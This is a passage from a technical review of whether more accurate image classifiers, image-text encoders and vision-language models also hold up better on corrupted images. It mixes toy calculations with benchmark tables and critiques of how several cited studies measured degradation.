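A random change to an input can't do more harm than the worst change of the same size. A proof that some classifier withstands every change up to size r therefore also shows that it withstands random changes up to that size. But a proof that accurate classifiers must fail when an attacker chooses the worst change doesn't limit how accurate they can be on randomly corrupted inputs.

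The invented task shows how much the kind of damage matters. The following accuracies are calculated for 10,000 weak features, with η = 0.03 and p = 95%:

| Change to the input | First feature only | Average of weak features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 99.9% |
| Each weak feature moves 0.06 against the label | 95% | 0.1% |
| Each weak feature moves 0.06 upwards, whatever the label | 95% | 50% |
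| Independent noise on every feature, standard deviation 0.06 | 95% | 99.9% |
| Independent noise on every feature, standard deviation 1 | 81% | 98.3% |

As the argument assumes, some evidence can be very informative on clean inputs but easily damaged by corruption. But the argument also assumes that the damage depends on the correct answer and pushes thousands of features the wrong way together, which doesn't carry over to corruption. Independent noise mostly cancels out when the features are averaged. Strong independent noise even reverses the result, making the supposedly reliable feature the fragile one.

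Real corruptions often affect pixels less independently than pixel noise does. Brightening, for instance, moves many pixel values in the same direction, as in the third row. This can reduce the accuracy of a classifier that relies on their average to chance, but not to zero, because it shifts inputs from both classes the same way.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) quantifies the gap between random and worst-case changes. If the decision boundary is nearly flat, random noise has to be about √d times as large as the smallest successful attack to change the answer, where d is the number of input values. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows that the two kinds of robustness are still related. For a linear classifier and a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, if noise of typical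 length 5.54 causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is only 0.23 away from the clean image. Several neural networks tested in the paper came close to this relationship, so models that perform better in noise also tend to need a larger change before an attack succeeds.

The reassuring theorem of Yang and colleagues covers only fairly mild corruption. For CIFAR-10, its limit r is about 0.106, or 27 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would change more than a quarter of pixel values by more than that, before clipping to the valid range. Heavy fog or a large loss of contrast can change them by much more.

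In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) tested random noise that stayed within the limit. An ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell from 91.7% on clean CIFAR-10 images to 59.3% on noisy ones, far short of the classifier that the theorem implies is possible, which would lose no accuracy to this noise. They argue that the trade-off is not inherent, partly because light noise during training raised both clean and noisy accuracy in a simple two-dimensional task.

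Severe corruption can destroy the information that a question depends on. If two scanned invoices differ in a single digit, enough blur will make them indistinguishable, and even the best possible model will lose accuracy on the blurred scans. This drop is unavoidable, but it is not a trade-off, because lowering the model's accuracy on sharp scans would not recover the digit.

### An illustration with two inputs

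A multimodal model can also face a trade-off in how much it relies on each input. The following example is hypothetical.

The correct answer is +1 or −1, with equal probability. The text gives evidence equal to the answer plus random noise of variance 1. The image gives evidence equal to the answer plus independent noise, with variance 0.25 when the image is clean and 4 when it is corrupted. The model multiplies the text evidence by a weight wt and the image evidence by a weight wv, adds the two, and answers with the sign of the total. If vt and vv are the variances of the text and image noise, its accuracy is

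Φ((wt + wv) / √(wt²vt + wv²vv))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, which means 1:4 for clean images and 1:0.25 for corrupted ones.

| Weights, text to image | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1:0 (text alone) | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1:0.25 | 89.3% | 86.8% |
| 1:1 | 96.3% | 81.4% |
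| 1:4 | 98.7% | 73.2% |
| 1:4 if clean, 1:0.25 if corrupted | 98.7% | 86.8% |

Between 1:0.25 and 1:4, any change to a fixed weight raises accuracy on either clean or corrupted images and lowers it on the other. The model that is best on clean images does worse on corrupted ones than it would with no image. Its relative corruption error, the measure used in the previous section, is about 175%.

Outside that range, the two accuracies do not conflict. For example, a model that ignores images can improve both by giving images a little weight. If both accuracies rise in an experiment, the original model may therefore just have been poorly tuned, and a trade-off could still appear with further tuning.

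The model in the last row detects corruption and changes its weighting, so it matches the best fixed weighting in each condition. The trade-off therefore comes from using one fixed weighting, and the task doesn't require it. The adaptive model still loses about 12 points under corruption because a noisy image contains less information, but it limits that loss without losing accuracy on clean images.

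This result assumes perfect detection. If the model misses 20% of corrupted images, regardless of what they show, its accuracy on corrupted inputs falls to 84.1%, the same as using text alone. If it wrongly flags 10% of clean images as corrupted, its clean accuracy falls to about 97.8%. A detector with a threshold that flags more images would miss fewer corrupted ones but wrongly flag more clean ones, so the choice of threshold can reintroduce a smaller trade-off.

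### Conflicts between corruptions

Making a model more robust to one corruption can also make it less robust to another. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain this with spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and shade, and high frequencies carry edges, texture and grain. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Pixel noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so it swamps the high ones. Many kinds of blur remove the high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect the low ones.

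A network that learns to ignore fine detail should perform better under noise and blur. But it will depend more on broad patterns, so it should do worse when fog or low contrast disturbs them. Ignoring detail should also reduce clean accuracy somewhat, because the detail is informative. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs reduced to high-frequency detail that people can barely see, and the networks still classified about half of them correctly.

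Training on noisy CIFAR-10 images produced the predicted pattern. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 92% under shot noise (the grain seen in low-light photos) but fell from 90% to 72% in fog and from 82% to 57% under contrast changes. A more direct test of the explanation used a filter to remove high frequencies from images before they reached the network. Accuracy rose from 73% to 89% under Gaussian blur but fell from 90% to 82% in fog and from 96% to 92% on clean images.

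An average over corruptions can hide such a conflict. Noise training raised the average over 15 corruptions from 77% to 83%, but it made performance on fog worse.

The explanation works less well for low frequencies. Yin and colleagues created random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog and trained a network on it. At the highest severity, its accuracy in real fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to do without high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images contain so much low-frequency information. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also describes robustness to fog and contrast changes as harder to achieve.

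A single method can also improve robustness to most of the corruptions tested. AutoAugment, a varied set of image transformations tuned for clean accuracy, raised clean accuracy slightly and improved results on 14 of the 15 corruptions. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes, which would have overlapped with the test. They still found that the network became less robust at some frequencies.

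### When label noise reverses the ranking

The ranking claim can also fail when no one deliberately trades one accuracy for the other. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies conditions under which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on shifted data. These conditions combine wrong labels in the training set with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct answer.

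Suppose a model trains until it fits every label, including the wrong ones. The wrong labels can't be predicted from the relevant features, so the model has to memorise them using nuisance features. Adding training data improves the model's use of the relevant features and raises ordinary accuracy. It also adds wrong labels to memorise, which spreads the model's weight over more nuisance features. If those features shift, a model trained on more data can make more errors than one trained on less.

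Their theorem concerns a linear classifier and a shift that leaves the relevant features untouched. It makes three assumptions about the classifier:

- Each nuisance feature it uses has a weight of size between τ and M, with τ above zero.
- The average shift pushes against those weights, with a strength γ above zero.
- Its scores for the inputs it classifies as positive are small enough for the shift to overturn, with a maximum of S.

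If the classifier uses k nuisance features and σ measures the random spread of the shift, the probability that a positively classified input changes sides is at least

1 − exp(−k(τγ − S/k)² / (2σ²M²))

This approaches 1 as k grows. The theorem puts a lower limit on errors after the shift, while the negative relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy comes from experiments. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was misleadingly correlated with the label. When label noise was heavy and the networks trained until they fitted every label, higher ordinary accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when training on noisy labels stopped before the networks fitted them all.

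Many input corruptions don't meet these conditions. Ordinary pixel noise averages zero, so on average it doesn't shift features against the model's weights, and blur damages relevant features along with irrelevant ones. Fog or a colour cast could come closer, since either can shift many features in a consistent direction, but that direction must also oppose the model's learned weights. In simulations by Sanyal and colleagues, the relation between clean and shifted accuracy turned positive again as the shift became perpendicular to the weights. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, derive a nearly linear positive relation when the shift's direction is random and independent of the model.

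## Comparisons across many image classifiers and image-text encoders

In theory, clean and corrupted accuracy can rise together or diverge, so the relationship has to be measured on real models. Researchers first did this with image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2021 and tested networks that are now old, but it is the source of the expectation that more accurate models are also more robust to corrupted inputs.

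### From AlexNet to ResNeXt

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. The table gives their results for eleven networks, and lower is better in every column. Mean corruption error (mCE) measures error on corrupted images, and relative mCE measures how much error rises from clean to corrupted images. Both are scaled so that AlexNet scores 100.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
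|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
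| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

The networks rank in almost the same order by clean error as by mCE. The rank correlation, calculated from the table, is 0.97, where 1 would mean identical orders. The few reversals are between networks with similar clean error. For example, DenseNet-121 makes slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones.

The degradation claim is harder to judge because the result depends on how the drop is measured. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean accuracy rose from 56.5% to 76.1%, and average corrupted accuracy, calculated from the published error rates, rose from about 21% to 39%. ResNet-50 is slightly less robust in absolute terms, losing 37.1 points compared with AlexNet's 35.4. It is clearly more robust in relative terms, losing 49% of its clean accuracy compared with AlexNet's 63%. On the logit scale, the two are about equally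 robust, with losses of 1.60 for ResNet-50 and 1.58 for AlexNet.

The results behind this average also varied widely by corruption. ResNet-50 lost 38% less accuracy than AlexNet when brightness changed, but 32% more under JPEG compression and 46% more under elastic distortion, which stretches small regions of the picture.

The DenseNet and ResNeXt networks did better on every measure. ResNeXt-101 lost only about 28 points on average. Among the other seven networks, clean error and relative mCE are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.11. Adding the two DenseNets and two ResNeXts raises the correlation to 0.69, so there is some support for the degradation claim, but only when these later designs are included.

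Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute the improvement to larger networks and to designs that combine more features within the network. Size seems to matter by itself, because DenseNet-161 beats the smaller DenseNet-121 in every column, and ResNeXt-101 does the same against ResNeXt-50. Heavier pruning of CondenseNet, a compact network, raised its clean error from 26.3% to 28.9% and its mCE from 80.8 to 84.6.

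### A straight line through hundreds of models

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* extended the comparison to 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions, including 38 types of corruption. It fitted its trend lines to the 78 models with standard training. The fit is almost perfect on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test images. There, r², the share of the variation in accuracy on one test set that accuracy on the other accounts for, is 1.00. On three other collections of undamaged images, r² ranges from 0.83 to 0.95.

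Several models outside the standard group scored well above the line relating clean accuracy to accuracy on corrupted images. Models with the same clean accuracy can therefore differ considerably in corrupted accuracy, and a developer may be able to raise corrupted accuracy without first raising clean accuracy.

The study also measured the weak link between robustness to corruption and robustness to natural shifts. Among the models outside the standard group, effective robustness to corruption had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and −0.01 with effective robustness on ObjectNet, a set of images of household objects in unusual positions and settings. The correlations were higher for two sets of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52, possibly because video frames often contain motion blur and compression.

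Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models of their own and ran about 100,000 evaluations. Their models ranged from simple methods, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, to deep networks. They used the probit scale, a close relative of the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with the number z for which Φ(z) = p. These are some of their results for models trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs:

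| Test images | R² of the straight line |
|---|---|
| New photographs (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| Fog | 0.990 |
| Brightness change | 0.940 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Miller and colleagues identify a close linear relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy for eight of the 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. These are fog, brightness, snow, frost, defocus blur, elastic distortion, spatter and changes in colour saturation. Several others showed no linear trend. Clean accuracy therefore predicts robustness to some corruptions much better than others, even for the same collection of models.

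For many corruptions, the relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy was closer to linear on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C. Miller and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it suggests that the worst CIFAR-10 results may understate how well clean accuracy predicts robustness on larger photographs, which are closer to what VLMs usually receive.

A close fit across a wide range of models is also weaker evidence about the top models than it seems. Suppose corrupted accuracy rises one point for each point of clean accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2 points around the line. If the models' clean accuracies have a standard deviation of 14 points, R² is 0.98. Among only the top models, whose clean accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, R² falls to 0.5 because the scatter around the line is as large as the spread in clean accuracy. The trend may therefore not reliably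 rank the top models, even if it reliably separates logistic regression from a deep network.

### Why Gaussian noise weakens the trend

Miller and colleagues' explanation for the poor fit resembles the spatial-frequency explanation in the previous section. Fine detail varies little between photographs, so a classifier can use a faint signal in it, but Gaussian noise can mask that signal.

For a linear classifier in their model, the two accuracies on the probit scale are

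clean: θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ)

noisy: θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²)

Here θ is the list of the classifier's feature weights, μ is the signal in those features, Σ describes their natural variation, and s² is the variance of the added noise. The noise term depends only on the size of the weights. Two classifiers with the same clean accuracy can therefore differ greatly in accuracy on noisy data if one of them reaches that clean accuracy by putting large weights on faint features.

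An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. One classifier uses a broad pattern with a signal of 1 and a variance of 1, and another uses fine detail with a signal of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01.

| Test images | Classifier using the broad pattern | Classifier using fine detail |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Noise of variance 1 added to both features | 76.0% | 57.9% |
| Noise that doubles each feature's own variance | 76.0% | 92.1% |

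The classifier that uses detail is more accurate than the other on clean images, but much less accurate when the same amount of noise is added to every feature. It remains more accurate when the noise is proportional to each feature's natural variation.

Miller and colleagues tested the idea by adding noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out other factors. It is also a practical reason for caution, because the grain in low-light photographs is closer to equal noise than to noise patterned like the images.

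### CLIP and other image-text encoders

CLIP seemed to be an exception to the trend. Miller and colleagues found that two CLIP models with about 60% accuracy on ImageNet scored well above the trend line for standard classifiers on a range of natural shifts. The models classified the images "zero-shot", without any training on ImageNet's labels.

This advantage does not appear to extend to corruption. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), which used CLIP as a pilot study, found that CLIP was not robust to synthetic shifts or adversarial attacks. It also attributed at least part of CLIP's success on natural shifts to overlap between training and test data. The original CLIP paper had concluded that CLIP was more robust than standard ImageNet classifiers. The correlation of only 0.24 among ImageNet models makes this disagreement less surprising.

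A separate question is whether more accurate CLIP models also do better on corrupted images. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) covers 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 fine-tuned ones and 127 ImageNet models. Its corruption tests included only some of the CLIP models and none of the ImageNet models, so they can't establish whether CLIP models handle corruption better than ImageNet models do. The corruptions were based on the three-dimensional layout of each scene. For example, fog gets thicker with distance, and incorrect focus blurs only objects at certain depths.

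The next table shows twelve of the models. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 are smaller and larger versions of the same type of image encoder. General accuracy is an average over the clean ImageNet images and six sets of naturally shifted ones, so it does not measure clean accuracy alone. Corrupted accuracy is an average over six corruptions at the highest severity.

| Training data | ViT-B/16, general | ViT-B/16, corrupted | ViT-L/14, general | ViT-L/14, corrupted |
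|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 61% | 32% | 68% | 38% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 67% | 35% | 76% | 45% |
| LAION-2B | 64% | 34% | 72% | 42% |
| DFN-2B | 70% | 40% | 78% | 50% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 43% | 19% | 72% | 43% |
| CommonPool, filtered | 53% | 26% | 75% | 46% |

(The larger encoder's CommonPool models drew on a bigger version of that collection.)

General and corrupted accuracy have a correlation of 0.99 across the twelve models, which fits the ranking claim well, although the correlation is this high partly because the two weak CommonPool models widen the range of scores. A straight line through the twelve models has a slope of 0.86, so the gap between the two scores tends to widen as general accuracy rises. The gap is 24 points for the weakest model and 28 for the strongest, but it falls from 56% to 36% of general accuracy. The change from AlexNet to ResNet-50 follows the same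 pattern, with a larger loss in points and a smaller relative loss.

Tu and colleagues also compared convolutional encoders, which scan an image with small filters, with vision transformers such as the ViT models. They found steeper lines for the convolutional encoders, meaning that corrupted accuracy rose faster with clean accuracy, and the difference grew at higher severities. They concluded that the convolutional encoders were more robust. The slopes alone don't establish this, because robustness at a given clean accuracy also depends on the height of the lines, and the steeper line could still lie below the other over part of the range.

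Tu and colleagues also compared models on undamaged ImageNet photographs sorted by features such as colour, texture and pose. CLIP models were more robust than other models on six of ten features, including colour, texture and object size, but less robust to unusual poses and partial views of objects. A model that does well on other natural variations may therefore still handle missing visual information poorly, although this comparison did not test corruption.

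### What these comparisons can and cannot establish

Clean accuracy and robustness are not always positively related. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models that forecast time series such as electricity use, and found a rank correlation of −0.544 between clean accuracy and robustness. The paper defines robustness as a small percentage increase in error, so this result contradicts the degradation claim but not the ranking claim. Ranking the same models by their average error on faulty data gives a correlation of about +0.05, so the clean ranking was nearly useless for choosing a model, though not reversed.

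The agreement between rankings on clean and faulty data also depended on the type of fault. When Zhao and colleagues briefly distorted the readings or disturbed the timing between related series, the correlations were 0.925 and 0.952. They fell to 0.032 and 0.055 when the team simulated a lasting change in the system with missing data, or a sensor failure that spread to other series.

A stable correlation between clean accuracy and robustness is useful for choosing among existing models, whatever its cause. If the models resemble those in the study and the expected damage resembles the corruptions tested, clean accuracy can help narrow the choice. Developers can seldom use the correlation to predict the effect of a particular change, because finished models differ in several ways at once. For example, the ViT-L/14 model trained on DFN-2B differs from the ViT-B/16 model trained on LAION-400M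 in size, amount of training data and filtering.

Filtering the CommonPool data while keeping the ViT-B/16 design raised general accuracy by 10 points and accuracy on corrupted images by 7. Better-selected data did not require a trade-off between the two in this case, although the gap between them grew by 3 points.

Miller and colleagues also varied the training of three types of model, one at a time. They changed the settings, trained on between 1,000 and 40,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and tested networks after each of 350 passes through the data. For fog, these changes moved the models along the existing line, with an R² above 0.99, so more data of the same kind improved accuracy on both clean and foggy images. This is evidence against a trade-off between the two under these changes, but it doesn't cover training on a different kind of data or changes aimed at robustness.

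The lines depend on the models' training data. Most of the classifiers in these studies shared a training set, and the clean test images came from the same source. When Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 images without retraining them, the models followed a separate line and lost less accuracy on new photographs. On wildlife images, models pretrained on ImageNet also followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Their theory predicts these differences because extra training data may contain information about the shift. Web images, for example, are sometimes blurred or heavily compressed.

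Because VLMs are trained on different mixtures of data, they may fall on several lines relating clean accuracy to robustness. Clean accuracy could then rank models on the same line well by robustness but still mislead a buyer who compares models on different lines.

An image-text encoder's results may also change once it becomes part of a VLM. Tu and colleagues gave encoders and VLMs the same four-option questions about computer-generated pictures of objects. SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP, chose the right object in 97% of the pictures with unusual backgrounds. When the VLM LLaVA used SigLIP as its encoder, accuracy was 84%, 92% or 93%, depending on which of three language models it used. These pictures were not corrupted, but the 9-point spread came entirely from the language model, which the encoder studies leave out.

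## Benchmarks of large vision-language models on corrupted images

When an image is poor, a VLM can still draw on its language model and the wording of the question, so results for classifiers and image-text encoders may not carry over to it. The ranking claim mostly does carry over. Wherever researchers have published enough figures to check, VLMs with higher clean accuracy also tend to have higher corrupted accuracy. Results for the degradation claim are inconsistent, and in one study they reverse for the same nine models depending on the questions. Rank correlations in this section are calculated from the published tables unless otherwise attributed.

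### Nine models on two sets of questions

In their main comparison, Saxena and colleagues tested nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on questions from MMBench and MMMU-Pro, each under 133 corrupted settings. The paper reports each model's clean accuracy, its visual gain (the part of its score that depends on having the picture) and its mean relative corruption error, or RCE (the average share of that gain lost to corruption). The corrupted accuracies in this table are clean accuracy minus the average drop in points, which is RCE multiplied by visual gain.

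| Model | MMBench clean | MMBench corrupted | MMBench RCE | MMMU-Pro clean | MMMU-Pro corrupted | MMMU-Pro RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 89.0% | 3.5% | 40.7% | 38.6% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 87.7% | 5.2% | 35.2% | 34.7% | 4.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 41.0% | 38.7% | 16.5% |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 86.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% | 31.2% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 86.5% | 3.9% | 31.5% | 32.0% | −6.8% |
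| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 86.3% | 4.4% | 31.2% | 31.1% | 1.0% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 83.9% | 6.0% | 42.0% | 41.2% | 5.2% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 82.8% | 7.7% | 37.3% | 35.9% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.3% | 82.5% | 6.4% | 33.0% | 30.4% | 24.2% |

Models that are more accurate on clean images also tend to be more accurate on corrupted ones, with a rank correlation of 0.85 on MMBench and 0.88 on MMMU-Pro. The correlation between clean accuracy and RCE is −0.54 on MMBench, where more accurate models tend to lose less to corruption, but +0.60 on MMMU-Pro, where the trend reverses. With nine models, a rank correlation must have an absolute value of at least about 0.70 to be significant at the 5% level. Neither RCE correlation is that strong, so the change of sign could be due to chance.

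Another, more specific explanation is that some models gain little from the MMMU-Pro images. The nine models score between 19.8% and 26.9% on that test without images and between 31.2% and 42.0% with clean images, and the highest scorers are mostly those that gain most from the images. Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B gain only 7.1 and 7.4 points. They have the two lowest clean scores and also the two lowest RCEs, because they have little image-based accuracy to lose to corruption.

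RCE is meant to account for this, but it is unreliable when the visual gain is so small. Corruption raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score in 74% of the 133 settings, which is unlikely to be a real benefit of damaged images. The model's clean score, which is used in all 133 comparisons, probably came out slightly low on these 532 questions. Without these two models, the correlation between clean accuracy and RCE on MMMU-Pro falls from 0.60 to 0.18. Leaving out only the top model, Qwen3-VL-30B, also weakens the MMBench correlation from −0.54 to −0.34.

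The table also shows that how models rank on clean accuracy depends on the benchmark. InternVL3.5-14B has the highest clean score on MMMU-Pro but the third-lowest on MMBench, and across all nine models the two clean rankings have a correlation of only 0.15. A buyer therefore risks a bigger mistake by relying on a leaderboard for the wrong kind of question than by ignoring corruption. Corruption can still change the order of models with similar scores. For example, Gemma 3 is ahead of three models on clean MMMU-Pro questions but behind all three on corrupted ones.

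### Mild-looking changes that cause large losses

Across all 133 settings, the average drop on MMBench was only about 2.5 points, but many settings were nearly harmless and a few were very damaging. The next table shows how many points two families of models lost at the low, middle and high settings of four corruptions.

| Corruption (low / middle / high) | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlarging the image) | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
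| Elastic distortion | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

On MMBench, upsampling by a factor of six lowered every model's score more than any other setting did, by 26 to 34 points. Such a large loss is surprising, because enlarging a picture by interpolation does not in itself remove detail. Glass blur, which scrambles neighbouring pixels, was unusual because it did the most harm at its lowest setting, which caused the 8-point loss mentioned earlier. Heavy JPEG compression had almost no effect on scores.

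Saxena and colleagues describe the models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suggest that moving pixels disturbs the small patches a vision encoder divides the image into, whereas changing the brightness leaves the layout of each patch intact. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not test it, for example by comparing encoders with different patch sizes.

Some of the spatial losses may come from scoring altered images against their original answers. MMBench scores fell by 10.3 points when images were turned upside down, 10.1 when their colours were inverted and 6.9 when they were mirrored. All three changes can alter the correct answer. A cup to the left of a plate is to its right in a mirror image, and a red car is no longer red once its colours are inverted. A model that described such an image accurately would be marked wrong. Upsampling and glass blur do not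 have this problem.

Across nine models tested on MMBench, clean accuracy was only weakly correlated with the largest drop from any single corruption (rank correlation −0.18). Upsampling lowered accuracy by 29.4 points for Qwen3-VL-30B, which had high clean accuracy, and by 32.1 points for Gemma 3, which had the lowest.

For a particular type of corruption, the model family can matter more than a small difference in clean scores. InternVL3.5-8B scores less than a point higher than Molmo2-4B on clean MMBench images, but it lost 13.7 points under the strongest shot noise, while the two Molmo2 models lost 5.6 on average. Molmo2 would therefore be the better choice for grainy photographs.

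A later version of the study, presented at ICML 2026, covers 15 models. Saxena and colleagues report the same weakness across model families, including in very large models, which makes it less likely that the problem is limited to small open models. Li, Wang and colleagues built *Res-Bench*, a benchmark of 14,400 samples at 12 resolutions, because ordinary tests do not check whether a model's performance stays stable when the image resolution changes.

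### Reasoning before answering

In the main comparison, the models had to answer with a single letter. Saxena and colleagues also asked two Qwen3-VL models to reason step by step, and tested the separate "Thinking" versions, which Alibaba trained to reason at length before they answer. These are the MMMU-Pro results, with corrupted accuracy calculated from the published drops:

| Model and mode | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Drop in points |
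|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, letter only | 31.5% | 32.0% | −0.5 |
| 4B, step by step | 32.1% | 30.8% | 1.3 |
| 4B Thinking | 43.5% | 41.0% | 2.5 |
| 8B, letter only | 35.2% | 34.7% | 0.5 |
| 8B, step by step | 42.0% | 38.9% | 3.1 |
| 8B Thinking | 50.0% | 46.2% | 3.8 |

The Thinking models are far more accurate than the letter-only models on both clean and corrupted images, but corruption lowers their accuracy by more points. In their worst settings, they lost 19.1 and 23.1 points on MMMU-Pro, compared with 7.4 and 8.9 for the letter-only versions. Reasoning probably helps the Thinking models extract more information from a clear image, so they lose more when the image is corrupted.

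Step-by-step prompting had mixed effects. On MMMU-Pro, it raised the 8B model's clean and corrupted accuracy. The 4B model's clean accuracy rose by 0.6 points and its corrupted accuracy fell by 1.2, but these changes amount to only a few questions, too few to show a trade-off. On MMBench, step-by-step prompting slightly lowered both models' clean and corrupted accuracy.

### A test on scientific questions

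*BRUCE*, by Saim Rehman and Muhammad Shafique, concludes that high accuracy on clean images does not reliably predict robustness. Rehman and Shafique tested up to seven models on each of three sets of chemistry and mathematics questions. They blurred, rotated or cropped the images or reduced their contrast, at four strengths each.

Their main measure, the Robustness Corruption Index (RCI), averages four signs of degradation. These are the relative drop in accuracy, the change in how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, the loss of variety in its answers, and a weighted share of answers that go from right to wrong. When a model doesn't provide confidence scores, RCI averages the other three. Lower is better. The results for chemistry questions from ScienceQA, with the drop calculated from the two accuracies, are:

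| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Drop in points | RCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.23% | 84.18% | 3.05 | 0.073 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.11% | 84.04% | 1.07 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.11% | 80.25% | 4.86 | 0.100 |
| ChemVLM-8B | 77.66% | 73.74% | 3.92 | 0.114 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.51% | 43.55% | 14.96 | 0.348 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.00% | 53.50% | 4.50 | 0.195 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 39.36% | 39.36% | 0.00 | 0.182 |

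Among the seven models, those with higher clean accuracy mostly degrade less, as measured by the paper's own index (RCI). The four models with the highest clean accuracy have the four lowest RCIs, and the rank correlation between clean accuracy and RCI is −0.79. This correlation is close to the threshold of significance for seven models and supports the degradation claim.

The plain drop in points, by contrast, has a correlation of 0.04 with clean accuracy. The contrast is sharper on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with five tested models, where clean accuracy has a correlation of −0.80 with RCI but +0.90 with the drop. The two weakest models on MathVista, at about 32% clean accuracy, lost nothing under corruption, yet they have the two highest RCIs. RCI evidently reflects something other than lost accuracy, so it can't show whether better models lose less accuracy.

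Rehman and Shafique rest their conclusion partly on Claude Opus 4.7, which has the worst RCI on the ScienceQA questions. But it ranks only fifth of the seven models on clean accuracy there, so it is a poor example of a strong but fragile model. Their second test, which cropped away more and more of the image from one side, supports the conclusion better. InternVL2.5-8B and GPT-4.1 both score 85.11% on clean images, but in the cropping test they averaged 42.75% and 69.95%, respectively. Neither their clean accuracy nor InternVL2.5-8B's excellent RCI predicted this difference.

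Several results in the paper seem more likely to reflect testing errors than the models' behavior. LLaVA-NeXT has exactly the same clean and average corrupted accuracy on both ScienceQA and MathVista, and its average RCI equals its maximum on both, as if all the corruptions had affected it identically. If the corrupted images had not changed its answers, its RCI should be zero, not 0.182. In the cropping test, its average ScienceQA accuracy was 46.88%, higher than on whole images. The corrupted images may never have reached the model.

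Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on clean questions from MMJEE, a set based on an Indian engineering entrance examination, but averaged 13.59% when parts of the same images were missing. Rehman and Shafique repeated the run with the same result and argue against an implementation error. The repetition rules out bad luck, but not a fault in the prompts or the program for reading the answers, because they used the same ones each time. Their table also lists an RCI of 0.298 for this model, although their formula for RCI divides by clean accuracy and is therefore undefined when clean accuracy is zero.

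The question sets seem to be small. The MMJEE percentages all fit a set of 46 questions, of which no model got more than ten right on clean images. Five of the seven models did better on the corrupted versions. On ScienceQA, six models' clean scores fit a set of 94 questions, but Gemini's 58.00% fits 100 instead, so Gemini may have answered a different selection. If there were 94 questions, InternVL2.5-8B lost one correct answer to corruption and Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost about three, a difference too small to show which model is more robust.

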